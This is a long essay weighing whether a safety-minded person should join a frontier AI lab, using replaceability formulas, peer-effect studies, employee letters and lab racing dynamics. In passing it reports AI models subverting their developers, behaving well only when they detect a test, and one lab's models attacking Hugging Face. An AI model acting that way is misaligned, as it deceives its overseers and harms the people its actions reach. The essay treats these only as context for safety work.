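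The result differs when the displaced candidate is a capabilities researcher. Suppose the hire takes an engineering post at one lab, and the displaced candidate does the same work at a rival that would not otherwise have filled the job. For someone who worries about the overall speed of AI progress, v(r, E) is then as bad as v(r, L), and the two cancel. The industry has gained an engineer, so the hire is responsible for the full direct harm of the post, even though somebody else would have taken it. If the rival would have hired another engineer anyway, that engineer is displaced in turn, and the harm is smaller only if somebody eventually leaves the industry.

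Independent bodies include evaluators, government institutes, nonprofits and universities. METR's trouble finding researchers suggests that an evaluator would benefit considerably from hiring a suitable candidate a lab had turned away. The candidate would fill a post that would otherwise be empty, so the chain of displacement would end there. Universities seem a less likely destination. Schneier reports in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* that studies have found a sharp rise in the number of AI researchers leaving universities for industry.

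But an evaluator that would take the next candidate would probably take the hire as well. If the two are equally good at both jobs, it makes no difference who takes which. Otherwise, the better arrangement depends on how much better each is at one job than at the other. Suppose the hire's work would be worth 10 at the lab and 8 at the evaluator, and the next candidate's would be worth 9 and 4. The hire is the better candidate for the lab, so the lab is right, for its own purposes, to choose the hire. But the two of them would contribute 10 + 4 = 14 if the hire accepts and 9 + 8 = 17 if the hire declines, so the hire should decline.

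The third possibility is that the next candidate goes into work unrelated to AI safety, such as building payment systems. This is most likely for general engineering and security posts, and it makes v(r, E) roughly zero. Todd argues that displacement matters much less when the displaced person doesn't share the hire's aims, and that the hire can probably often ignore it. Ignoring displacement is reasonable if the person builds payment systems but unsafe if they join a rival lab, because someone unconcerned about AI risk can still do a lot to help or hinder the hire's aims.

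Even if the next candidate shares those aims, people further along the chain may not. Someone who comes second for an interpretability job has probably applied for similar jobs elsewhere, but the person they displace may care more about another problem, and the one after that may mainly want a good salary. If a tenth of the people in a community share the hire's priorities, the hire might eventually discount later gains to about a tenth of their apparent value. Gains near the start of the chain therefore deserve more weight. They are also easier to estimate, since an applicant can ask a hiring manager what kind of job the runner-up would probably take instead.

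### What the hire gives up

The hire's departure from their outside option can also start a chain of replacements. If a nonprofit loses a researcher to a lab and quickly finds someone nearly as good, the loss is much smaller than v(h, O), and S should include that correction. If the nonprofit can't find anyone, it loses nearly all of v(h, O). A shortage of candidates for independent posts increases both the value of a displaced candidate taking one and the loss from the hire leaving one.

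A candidate like Carlsmith can have a wide range of options. Before he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, two of his teammates had gone elsewhere, Tom Davidson to the research organisation Forethought in early 2025 and Lukas Finnveden to Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, that summer. Carlsmith said that if he left Anthropic, the most likely reason would be that he could do better work elsewhere. He wasn't confident that the company was the best place for him, but he thought it plausible enough to be worth finding out. If the job is a trial and the outside option will still be there in a year, joining means giving up a year of that other work instead of a whole career of it. The hire gives up more if the independent post is open now and someone else will fill it.

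People can leave a lab for an evaluator. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, a Spanish profile of the organisation, reports that METR had recently hired Joe Benton from Anthropic and also employs Josh Engels, who came from Google DeepMind. Barnes had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. These examples don't show how many others would like to make the move but can't afford it.

The pay gap is probably large, though a fair comparison would need offers to the same person from both sides. OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 for its Head of Preparedness. METR raised $71 million for its whole organisation in the six months before August 2026, which would pay about 128 people at that rate for one year if all of it went on salaries. Schneier relays a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, or about $62.5 million a year, but that researcher had co-founded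 a start-up that trained agents to use computers, so the offer is weak evidence of what safety staff earn.

A pay gap this large makes the next candidate more likely to join a rival lab than an evaluator. Mint adds that the most sought-after researchers have often put values above money, but its examples are people who left OpenAI, at least one of them for another lab that could presumably also pay well. These examples don't show that many researchers would accept a nonprofit salary.

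A lab's higher pay affects AI risk only through how the hire uses it. The hire can donate some of it, and an Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith's post had pledged half of his or her equity to charity. But according to Xataka, METR does not accept money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees, so a hire who wanted to help METR could not take the better-paid lab job and donate the difference.

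An applicant can roughly compare donations with work by asking an organisation how large a donation would make up for losing them. Twelve organisations in the effective altruism movement once answered this question about their most recent hire, and their answers averaged between $126,000 and $505,000 a year. Employers have a reason to exaggerate, and the figures are years old. An evaluator that has money but can't find researchers might now name a much larger sum.

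### What work requires a lab

Some safety work is hard to do outside a frontier lab. A university could have afforded most of Chen and colleagues' experiments with automated safety research, but their test on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 required a model that only Anthropic had. Writing Claude's constitution is even harder to do from outside, since Anthropic decides what goes into it. Carlsmith also wanted to work closely with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice, and to find out what his more abstract plans had missed.

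Outsiders can now do more of this work. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the four organisations can use unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for evidence that training rewarded models for subverting their developers and checking whether OpenAI would detect reasoning behind such behaviour. Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to analyse models' internals and monitor training runs.

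That includes much of what an alignment researcher might join OpenAI to do. But the access has limits. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomed the agreements and approved of the four organisations, but argued that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

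Evaluators also depend on the labs' continued cooperation. METR uses the labs' models and many free tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. If Balesni and Korbak are right, insiders have less freedom to help evaluators than the formal agreements suggest.

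Independent evaluators have the advantage of being able to study several labs. Business Standard notes that METR's 2026 risk assessment involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A researcher at METR can compare their practices and publish the result, while an employee at one of them knows that company far better but sees little of the others. For someone whose main skill is testing models, v(h, O) at an evaluator may therefore be close to or above v(h, L). A lab is still much better for someone who wants to help decide how it trains its next model.

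### Too much talent in one company

Carlsmith called the concentration of safety talent at Anthropic "a real concern". People who work together may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticise their employer in public. If many of them depend on one company, its failure would also damage much of the field. Some of them would also be more useful at a nonprofit, in government or at another lab.

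He replied that Anthropic was notably better for him than anywhere else for the work he wanted to do on Claude's character, and that having many colleagues with the same concerns brings some benefits. Beyond that, he said he was mostly "biting the bullet". This reply is strong for someone with an unusual opportunity at one company, but weak for an applicant who could do similar research at several places, because that applicant would add to the concentration without getting much in return.

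The loss is greater if each additional safety researcher adds less than the one before. If, for illustration, a safety team's value rises with the logarithm of its size, a fourth person on a team of three would add nearly 60 times as much as a 201st on a team of 200. Olson counted two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI, which suggests that team sizes do differ this much. But the larger team could still be the better choice if the fourth person would have no computing power and a manager who doesn't listen.

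Whether a particular hire adds to the concentration also depends on whom Anthropic would otherwise have hired. If that person is from the same community, the number of safety-minded people at Anthropic is the same either way, and the displaced candidate can work elsewhere. If Anthropic would have hired someone from outside the community, or nobody, the hire takes one more person away from the independent organisations and other labs.

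The same reasoning applies to the company as a whole. Carlsmith felt worse about the AI landscape when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he warned that the comparison has to include what all of its current staff would be doing instead. He acknowledged that the talent Anthropic has attracted is one argument that the company does more harm than good. Imagining the world without Anthropic but ignoring the work its safety researchers would do at other organisations would be the same mistake as ignoring what a single hire would otherwise do.

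## Effects on colleagues, later recruits and rival labs

A new employee also affects people who have not changed jobs. Colleagues may do better work or change their views, outsiders may apply because somebody they respect has joined, and rival labs may react to what the company does next. These effects are part of S in the formula, along with the displacement chain and the work that AI agents could do in an empty post.

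The next candidate would have affected people too. If B(h) is the value of everything the hire leads others at and around the lab to do, and B(r) is the same for the next candidate, the amount to add to S is:

**B(h) − q·B(r)**

The hire would also have had colleagues in the outside option, so any good the hire would have done them has to come off.

### What a specialist does for colleagues' work

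Good researchers tend to work with other good researchers, so comparing people with and without eminent colleagues shows little about the effect of those colleagues. Economists have avoided this problem by studying researchers who lost a colleague for reasons unrelated to their work.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003. The 112 came from a list of about 10,000 scientists, roughly the top 5% of the field, and all were 67 or younger and still doing research. They each had an average of 47 coauthors on American medical faculties. The study matched these coauthors with similar scientists whose own eminent collaborators were still alive and compared how much the two groups published, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

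After a star scientist died, coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The drop grew over time and became statistically significant only after three or four years, perhaps because coauthors were still using the star's last ideas. Output fell by 12.2% among coauthors who worked on the most similar topics. Coauthors of heavily cited stars lost more output than others, but coauthors of stars who were especially well funded or had ties to grant committees did not. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, not access to money.

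If the 47 coauthors were about equally productive, a loss of 5 to 8% each would equal the entire output of two to four of them. That could easily exceed the difference between what a hire and the next candidate would each produce themselves. But the scientists who died were exceptional, and Azoulay and colleagues did not expect the death of an ordinary coauthor to have as large an effect.

Waldinger's 2012 study of German universities, *Peer effects in science*, seems to contradict this. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect academics, and 13 to 18% of university researchers lost their posts within about a year, according to Onozuka's 2012 Japanese-language summary of the research. Some departments lost more than half their staff, while others lost no one. Waldinger used these differences to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed,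 with records from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that losing colleagues in the same department made them less productive, even when the colleagues were outstanding.

The two studies differ mostly in whom they count as a colleague. Waldinger's result concerns people in the same department. Azoulay and colleagues studied coauthors wherever they worked, and found that those at the star's own institution did no worse than the rest. In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger reported that coauthor quality did strongly affect professors' productivity, and that department quality mattered a great deal to PhD students. So working on the same problems seems to matter much more than working in the same building, except for people too junior to have contacts elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues were cautious about their result on location, because a university may compensate a department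 that loses a star.

A safety team at a lab is more like a group of coauthors than a university department, because its members share projects and many are early in their careers. Suppose a respected specialist would raise the output of 20 close colleagues by 8% each, and the next candidate would raise it by 6%. If there is a 0.9 probability that the lab would otherwise fill the post, the specialist's advantage is 20 × 0.08 − 0.9 × 20 × 0.06, or about half of one colleague's output. That is worth having, but it is only about a third of the 1.6 that the specialist might claim by ignoring the next candidate.

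Declining a job is also very different from dying, because a specialist who stays at a university goes on publishing, and researchers at the lab can read the papers and ask questions. If distance matters as little as these studies suggest, the lab's staff would get much of the benefit anyway. Confidentiality weakens this point, since an outsider can't help with a problem that employees aren't allowed to describe. But a specialist who joins may no longer be able to discuss their best ideas with former collaborators, so part of what colleagues inside the lab gain is a loss to people outside it.

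### Who influences whom

Many safety-minded applicants hope to change how their colleagues think. The argument is that people who work together come to share beliefs, so a lab will take the risk of catastrophe more seriously if its capabilities researchers regularly talk to somebody who worries about it. Some people think an engineer can do this better than a safety researcher, because colleagues expect the safety team to worry.

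80,000 Hours treats influence on a company's culture as a possible bonus and advises against making it a main reason to join. It warns that employees may come to take the risks less seriously because of social pressure rather than better arguments. It thinks they are unlikely to reverse their views completely, since the leading companies have at least some concern about the risks. But colleagues tend to believe already in the company's decisions, and pay that rewards staying makes it harder for employees to conclude that they should leave.

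Critics of joining a frontier lab argue that people overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. In one version of the argument, net influence has to sum to zero across a group, so not everyone can influence others more than they are influenced, although almost everyone expects to.

Suppose nine colleagues rate the danger from AI at 50 out of 100, and a newcomer rates it at 90. Each of the ten then moves a tenth of the way towards the average view of the other nine. The newcomer's rating falls by 4 points, to 86, and each colleague's rises by 0.44, a total of 4 points across the nine. If this continues, all ten end up at 54.

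The critics are right that the newcomer changes much more than anyone else. But the newcomer still makes the team slightly more cautious, because it would have stayed at 50 if the lab had hired someone whose rating was 50. The harm comes later, when someone who joined at 90 in order to sound the alarm has moved to 54. They may then fail to sound it, and will take the weaker view to their next job. The newcomer's influence is also probably smaller than in the example, which gives all ten people equal weight. A junior employee probably listens to a manager more than the manager listens to them, and if the nine colleagues ignored the newcomer completely, everyone would end up at 50.

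Nobody seems to have measured how employees' views change after they join a frontier lab. The safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 had evidently kept their concerns, but people who gradually stop worrying don't announce it. An applicant therefore can't learn much from public cases about whether employees more often keep their concerns or lose them.

### Speaking together

Employees have more power as a group than the replaceability of each one suggests. A lab that can replace any engineer within a few months can't replace several hundred at once. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman for allegedly being dishonest. As 80,000 Hours recounts, employees threatened to leave, Altman regained control, and board members lost their seats. That was a victory for staff, but not for the people who wanted the board to be able to restrain the company. Collective pressure pushes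 a lab towards what most of its employees want, and a safety-minded hire may be in the minority.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), released on 28 July 2026, was a more cautious collective action. Its signatories, all employees of AI companies, warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but did not ask for a slowdown now. A launch-day copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. By early August, Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324.

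The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relayed a rough calculation, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. If the next candidate for a job at Anthropic had the average chance of signing, hiring someone certain to sign would add 0.9 signatures on average. The next candidate for a safety job would probably have been much more likely than average to sign, so someone certain to sign would add less in that job.

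Readers in Washington are unlikely to notice one more name on a list of 1,134. News reports mostly gave round numbers and named the famous signatories. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) mentioned OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders. A senior hire whose name reporters would print adds more than a junior one, but there are few such people, and the lab's other leaders may sign anyway.

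An ordinary employee's signature may matter more to close colleagues. John Schulman, who had by then left Anthropic and become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that people know something and know that everyone else knows it. Employees who privately favour caution may keep quiet until they learn how many colleagues agree. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories were anonymous, so some people were evidently reluctant to agree publicly, and an early signature from a teammate might have reassured them. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* covered an earlier letter on military AI whose signatories had a similar aim. They believed officials could play the companies off against each other only while employees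 didn't know where their counterparts stood.

It's hard to find evidence that *Pacing the Frontier* changed what any lab wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and its chief executive was among the signatories. Because staff and leaders agreed, this was a much easier test than one in which employees opposed their employer. The wording was also mild enough for people with very different views to accept. Zvi quotes one OpenAI signatory who opposed stopping AI development and another who thought an indefinite ban might become necessary. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the text played down the danger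 that AI could destroy civilisation.

In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws also called on the labs to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development. But they wrote after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and might have made the same demand without any letter from employees. In December, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

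Pressure on a narrower question has worked. Until May 2024, OpenAI used employees' financial stakes to get them to sign agreements not to criticise the company after leaving, and it stopped only after a public outcry. The outcry depended on somebody revealing the practice, which a single well-informed employee can do. One person may therefore do more good by revealing something outsiders don't know than by adding a name to a statement that a thousand others have signed.

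### People who follow the hire

A respected researcher who joins a lab can recommend former colleagues for jobs there, and may persuade others to apply just by having chosen it. Those recruits may bring recruits of their own. If each new arrival attracts m further people on average, and m is less than one, the total number who follow is:

**m + m² + m³ + … = m / (1 − m)**

The total is a quarter of a person if m is 0.2 and one person if m is 0.5. A famous hire might attract three people directly, and if m is 0.2 for each of them, the total is 3.75. But people who apply for a fixed number of posts mostly displace other applicants. If the headcount effect is 0.25, those 3.75 willing recruits add a little under one person to the lab's staff. The next candidate might also have attracted some people.

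The labs don't appear to publish how many of their employees came through referrals, so the size of m is a guess. Colleagues have moved together, as when seven people left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic and Leike and Schulman later joined them. They may have been following people they respected, but people who are unhappy with the same employer for the same reasons also tend to leave for the same place. Azoulay and colleagues offer a slight reason for doubt. They tested whether stars mattered because they introduced scientists to each other, and found that the coauthors of the best-connected stars did not lose significantly more than the coauthors of other stars.

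The kind of people who follow a hire to a lab matters as much as the number. Friends of a safety-minded hire are likely to be safety-minded too, so they may improve the lab's safety work, but the field is small and their move leaves other organisations short of staff. A reputation for safety also attracts other people. Critics of the labs argue that well-known safety researchers make a company attractive to idealistic engineers, most of whom then help to build more powerful models. If a hire brings in one alignment researcher and two engineers who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry, an applicant who fears faster progress may have to count the three together as a net loss.

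People who join for the mission may also accept lower pay, which could let the lab employ more of them. A team with $10 million for salaries can employ 20 people at $500,000 each, or 25 at $400,000. The argument is strongest when the team has a fixed salary budget and few other constraints. If computing power limits its research, five more people may add little. The company may also spend the savings outside the team, on more chips or salespeople.

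There is little sign that people take large pay cuts to work at frontier labs. According to 80,000 Hours, government institutes can't match the labs' salaries. An employee who donates half of a standard salary makes a sacrifice but doesn't save the lab any money. People who work for much less than they could earn are easier to find at nonprofits and in government, so willingness to accept lower pay probably subsidizes the labs' critics and evaluators more than the labs.

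An estimate of q from the market model already includes employers' benefit from cheaper labour. To avoid counting that benefit twice, S should include only further savings, such as those that arise if the hire persuades other people by example to accept lower pay.

### Safety work that speeds up the lab

Someone hired to make models safer may also make them more profitable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the lab trains the first model to give answers the second scores highly. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The underlying model had already learned a great deal from text, and the extra training made it far more likely to do what a user asked.

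A capable model that ignores instructions is of little use to customers. Alignment research that makes the model follow instructions therefore helps the company sell it and attract investors, and the company can spend the money on training a larger model. On this argument, alignment research can hasten dangerous AI even if nobody on the alignment team works on making models more capable.

80,000 Hours accepts the mechanism but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall. It thinks training larger models on more data speeds up progress more directly than anything done to a model afterwards. It also notes that slower progress now might mean faster progress later. If computing power kept growing while research paused, developers could use all the added power at once when research resumed, leaving less time to study each new generation of models. The time lost to a popular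 product would then matter less than it appears to, though this depends on chip production growing just as fast without the demand such products create.

The history of human feedback can't settle the argument, because nobody knows when another lab would have developed something similar. Every company selling a chatbot wants it to follow instructions, so it might not have taken long. By the same reasoning, safety work is likely to have the largest side effects when it fixes faults that customers notice, such as misunderstanding them or refusing harmless requests. A lab would pay to fix these faults even if it had no interest in catastrophe. Customers are much less likely to notice that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Work on hidden problems like this probably increases sales less, and a lab would be slower to do it without people who care about it.

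The acceleration matters most for a hire whose post the lab would have struggled to fill. Safety researchers in such posts therefore have the most reason to ask whether their work will mainly improve the product.

### Whether rivals race or copy

Other labs can respond to a competitor's progress by speeding up. Suppose there are two labs, and one of them makes a decision that moves its work forward by a month. Each then speeds up by a fraction β of whatever the other gains. If the first lab ends up x months ahead of its original schedule and the second y months ahead of its own, then:

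x = 1 + β·y and y = β·x

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 / (1 − β²), and so y = β / (1 − β²). Adding them gives:

**x + y = 1 / (1 − β)**

If β is 0.5, the original month becomes two months of combined acceleration. But β could be negative, because, as 80,000 Hours notes, labs compete for a limited supply of chips, researchers and investment, so one company's growth may hold another back. If β is −0.25, the combined gain is 0.8 of a month. The same equations apply to a safety practice that a competitor partly copies, with x and y standing for improvements in safety.

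The best evidence for racing is what people at the labs report. *Pacing the Frontier*, which some of them signed, says that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Release dates are weaker evidence. Zvi's *AI #195* lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a short period in November 2026, which is consistent with racing but could also happen if the labs were benefiting from the same advances.

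A lab can sometimes slow down despite the pressure. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks that autumn without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But a company near the front may be able to absorb a pause of a few weeks, and the delay is poor evidence of what it would do if being cautious might set it back a year.

There is also good evidence that labs copy each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's responsible scaling policy with their own within about a year. In September 2026, Altman pledged to admit outside evaluators within hours of a similar promise from Anthropic's chief executive, though OpenAI later agreed to less access than he had pledged. OpenAI has since tried to start a practice of its own. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, it published how its models' perplexity had changed over time and called on other labs to do the same. Perplexity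 measures how badly a model predicts text, so a steady fall would show outsiders how fast the underlying models are improving.

In these cases labs copied announcements faster than substance. They may also have had motives other than safety. In the December article, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Anthropic's proposals for regulation an attempt to impose costs that large labs can absorb and start-ups can't. If he is right, labs will copy rules that burden smaller competitors more readily than rules that limit themselves. This motive could explain support for mandatory audits, but it is hard to see how it would explain a six-week delay in training.

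People who defend working at a lab often say that its competitors would have done the same things anyway. In an online exchange in 2023, one critic replied that this assumes too much certainty about what would have happened. The critic thought that only OpenAI and Anthropic had products at the frontier then, so there were not many rivals ready to replace either. The critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI forward by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without a competitor.

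The number of rivals makes a large difference to how long a lab can delay an advance by holding back. Suppose each rival would take a year on average to reach the same advance, and could reach it at any moment with equal probability. If the rivals work independently, the average wait for the first of them is 12 months divided by their number. A lab that holds back therefore delays the advance by an average of one month if it has twelve rivals and six months if it has two. The delay could be much longer if the two rivals are less independent, perhaps because each is waiting to see whether the idea works for somebody else.

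The critic's opponent in the exchange doubted that the effect was so large. The opponent argued that releasing a product three months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by three months, because research continues whether or not the public can see it, and that an early release also alerts governments sooner. The opponent had worried more about this kind of acceleration in 2022, but it seemed to matter less once ChatGPT had drawn money and talent into the field.

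Both points still apply, but to different kinds of work. By 2026 several American labs and a group of Chinese developers were close enough to the frontier that a routine improvement at one of them would soon have appeared at another. The same can't be assumed of work that no lab has tried, including new safety practices. If it's uncertain whether a rival would have made a dangerous breakthrough, it's equally uncertain whether anyone else would have written the first scaling policy, so the people who wrote it can claim more credit.

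Any one employee usually has very little effect on rival labs. Competitors react to products, papers and published policies, and they can't see most of what a new colleague changes. If a lab of 200 people brought transformative AI forward by four months, the average would be about 14 hours per employee. For a lab of 5,000, it would be about 35 minutes, and a hire's counterfactual effect would be smaller still if the lab would otherwise have hired someone else. A hire who helps write a policy that three other companies adopt, or who finds the method behind the next ChatGPT, has a much larger effect than the average.

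## When replaceability favours joining and when it counts against it

S is often small because one ordinary employee has little effect on rival labs. The case for joining then depends mostly on the other terms in the formula. A high fill probability, q, can strengthen or weaken that case, depending on whether the next candidate would do better work, by the hire's standards, at the lab or somewhere else.

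### The direction rule

If S stays fixed, raising q changes the hire's impact in proportion to:

**v(r, E) − v(r, L)**

Whether replaceability favours joining depends on the value of the next candidate's work elsewhere minus the value of their work at the lab. If the difference is positive, replaceability favours joining, because the hire keeps the next candidate out of a post where they would do more harm, or less good, than elsewhere. If it is negative, the hire keeps the next candidate from more useful work, and high replaceability is a reason to decline.

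Two engineers with the same job offer can therefore draw opposite conclusions from being replaceable. Suppose both know that if they declined, the lab would quickly hire somebody who would otherwise build payment systems. The engineer who thinks the lab does a great deal of good has less reason to join, because it would do that good without them. The other thinks the lab is dangerous and has less reason to refuse, since refusing wouldn't reduce the danger.

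### Three applicants

Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Assume at first that neither the hire nor the next candidate would do anything of value elsewhere, and that S is zero.

Suppose a safety researcher, A, would do work worth 8 at the lab, and the next candidate would do work worth 6. If q is the probability that the lab would hire the next candidate if A declined, A's impact is 8 − 6q.

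B is an engineer who worries about catastrophe and would use the discretion the job allows to limit the harm. B's work would still be worth −2, but the next candidate is unconcerned, and their work would be worth −6. B's impact is −2 + 6q, which is zero when q is one third.

C is as concerned as B but much better at the job. C speeds up the lab's work so much that the extra harm cancels the benefit of C's extra care, leaving C's work worth −6, the same as the next candidate's. C's impact is therefore −6 + 6q, which is zero if the lab is certain to fill the post and negative otherwise.

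| Assumptions | Applicant | Impact | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only work at the lab counts | A | 8 − 6q | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| | B | −2 + 6q | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| | C | −6 + 6q | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| The hire has an outside option worth 3 | A | 5 − 6q | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| | B | −5 + 6q | −5 | −2 | 1 |
| The next candidate's other work also counts | A | 5 − 2q | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| | B | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

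An outside option worth 3 lowers A's and B's impact by 3 whatever q is. Both now break even when q is five sixths, but A's impact is positive below that point and B's is positive above it. If q is 0.9, A's impact is −0.4 and B's is +0.4, so the researcher should turn down the useful job and the engineer should take the harmful one. This odd result comes from assuming that the next candidate would otherwise do nothing that matters.

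The last two rows of the table drop that assumption. Suppose the researcher A displaces would do safety work worth 4 at an independent evaluator. A's impact becomes 8 − 6q + 4q − 3, or 5 − 2q, which is positive at every value of q. Suppose the engineer B displaces would do the same work at a rival lab, which would not otherwise have filled its post. That work is worth −6 in either place, so the harm B hoped to prevent only moves to another company. The two terms cancel, and B's impact is −5 whatever q is.

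B's impact depends on whether the industry gains a person. If B's lab would certainly have filled the post, but there is a three-quarters chance that the displacement chain ends with somebody leaving the industry, B prevents an average of 4.5 of the 6 units of harm. The impact is then −5 + 4.5, or −0.5, and a small change in the other numbers could make it positive.

B also has to be right about the next candidate's attitude. In the earlier version, the displaced engineer does nothing of value or harm elsewhere, B has an outside option worth 3, and q is one. If the next candidate would be just as careful as B with probability p, B's impact is 1 − 4p, which is negative when p is above 1/4.

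### Care against speed

B and C differ in skill, and many concerned engineers may be closer to C than they expect. Suppose a concerned engineer removes 5% of the harm from each piece of work but gets 15% more done than the next candidate. The total harm is then 0.95 × 1.15, or about 1.09, times what the next candidate would have caused. To do no more harm than the next candidate, this engineer would have to remove about 13% of the harm from each piece of work, and few ordinary engineering posts give anyone that much discretion.

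B's numbers, in which concern for safety removes two thirds of the harm, therefore apply to an unusual job. They might fit a manager who can stop a training run or keep a discovery private. An engineer who improves training efficiency to a manager's specification can hardly make the work two thirds less harmful without doing two thirds less of it, which the lab would notice.

### When q does not matter

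The impact is always an average of two cases:

**impact = (1 − q) × (impact if the post would stay empty) + q × (impact if the lab would fill it)**

If both are positive, the applicant should join whatever the fill probability q is, and if both are negative, the applicant should decline. The fill probability can change the decision only when the two have different signs. In the last two rows of the table, A should accept and B should refuse, and neither needs to know how the lab hires.

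This partly answers 80,000 Hours' complaint that replaceability is usually too hard to model. An applicant can estimate the two cases separately and needs to consider q only if the estimates favour different decisions. The estimates may still be very rough, because the value of safety research and the harm of faster progress are both hard to judge, but they would be hard to judge even if nobody were replaceable.

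### Excusing the harm and keeping the good

Applicants can make almost any job look good if they consider what the next candidate would do only when it helps their case. The most tempting way to do this is to assume that the harm would happen anyway but the good would not. Suppose the holder of a post does 5 units of good and 4 of harm. If the lab would otherwise certainly hire someone identical, the hire's net impact is zero. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the net impact is 1. An applicant who leaves out the harm but counts all the good gets 5, which is wrong in both cases.

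Let g be the good and k the harm that each person does in the post. Leaving aside the outside option, the next candidate's other work and S, the impact is:

**(g_h − q·g_r) − (k_h − q·k_r)**

The same q applies to the good and the harm. The harm cancels only if q is close to one and the next candidate would do about as much of it. But if q is close to one, the hire can claim all of the good only if the next candidate would do none of it. So the harm can be replaceable and the good irreplaceable only if the next candidate matches the hire in skill but not in values. If the next candidate in the example would do 4 units of harm but only 1 of good, the hire's impact is 1 + 3q, which is at most 4.

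The test also applies to reasoning against joining. Someone who refuses the job because the good would happen anyway, but counts all of the harm as their own, gets −4. That figure would be right only if the next candidate did just as much good and no harm.

Assumptions about how the next candidate would behave inside the lab must also be consistent with assumptions about how they would behave outside it. Suppose B assumes that the next candidate would do harm worth −6 in the post but safety work worth 4 elsewhere. With an outside option of 3, B's impact is −5 + 10q, or as much as 5. But this requires an engineer who is reckless at the lab and conscientious everywhere else. In the 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd pointed out that a displaced candidate could at least donate part of a salary if no good post was open. An engineer unconcerned about safety probably wouldn't do that.

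Training is one benefit that can pass the test. A concerned engineer and an unconcerned one would learn the same skills at a lab, but only the concerned one is likely to use them later for safety. Expert 1 in the survey by 80,000 Hours thought that for junior technical staff, the good from these skills probably outweighs the harm from the staff's contribution to capabilities, even if capabilities work is quite harmful. Suppose B's training would later allow safety work worth 10, and there is a 40% chance that B moves into safety. The training then adds 4 to B's impact at every value of q. If B could learn half as much at an ordinary software company, training at the lab adds only 2.

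Zvi Mowshowitz argued against this plan in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* (2024). He said that people absorb a company's culture more than they expect, so after several years of capabilities work they may no longer want to switch. The lab may also not let them join its safety team, and an extra safety researcher will be worth less once the field has grown. Each of these objections reduces the 4. In an interview for 80,000 Hours (2026), Todd advised people to weigh their career stage against how urgent the risks are. Five years of training makes little sense for someone who expects the decisive period to come in three.

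### What the public disagreement is about

People who defend harmful lab work by appeal to replaceability assume that someone else would certainly fill the post (q = 1) and would do as much harm. On those assumptions, the hire's impact at the lab is zero. 80,000 Hours disputes both, because it takes high pay as a sign that talent is scarce and an offer as a sign that the hire is more skilled than the next candidate. Both signs are weak, but any chance that the post would stay empty, or that the hire would speed up the lab's work more than the next candidate would, makes the expected impact negative.

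That reply works against C, but it doesn't refute B, whose argument depends on being more careful than the next candidate. To refute B, a critic has to show that B's values differ little from the next candidate's, or that the engineer B displaces will do the same harm elsewhere.

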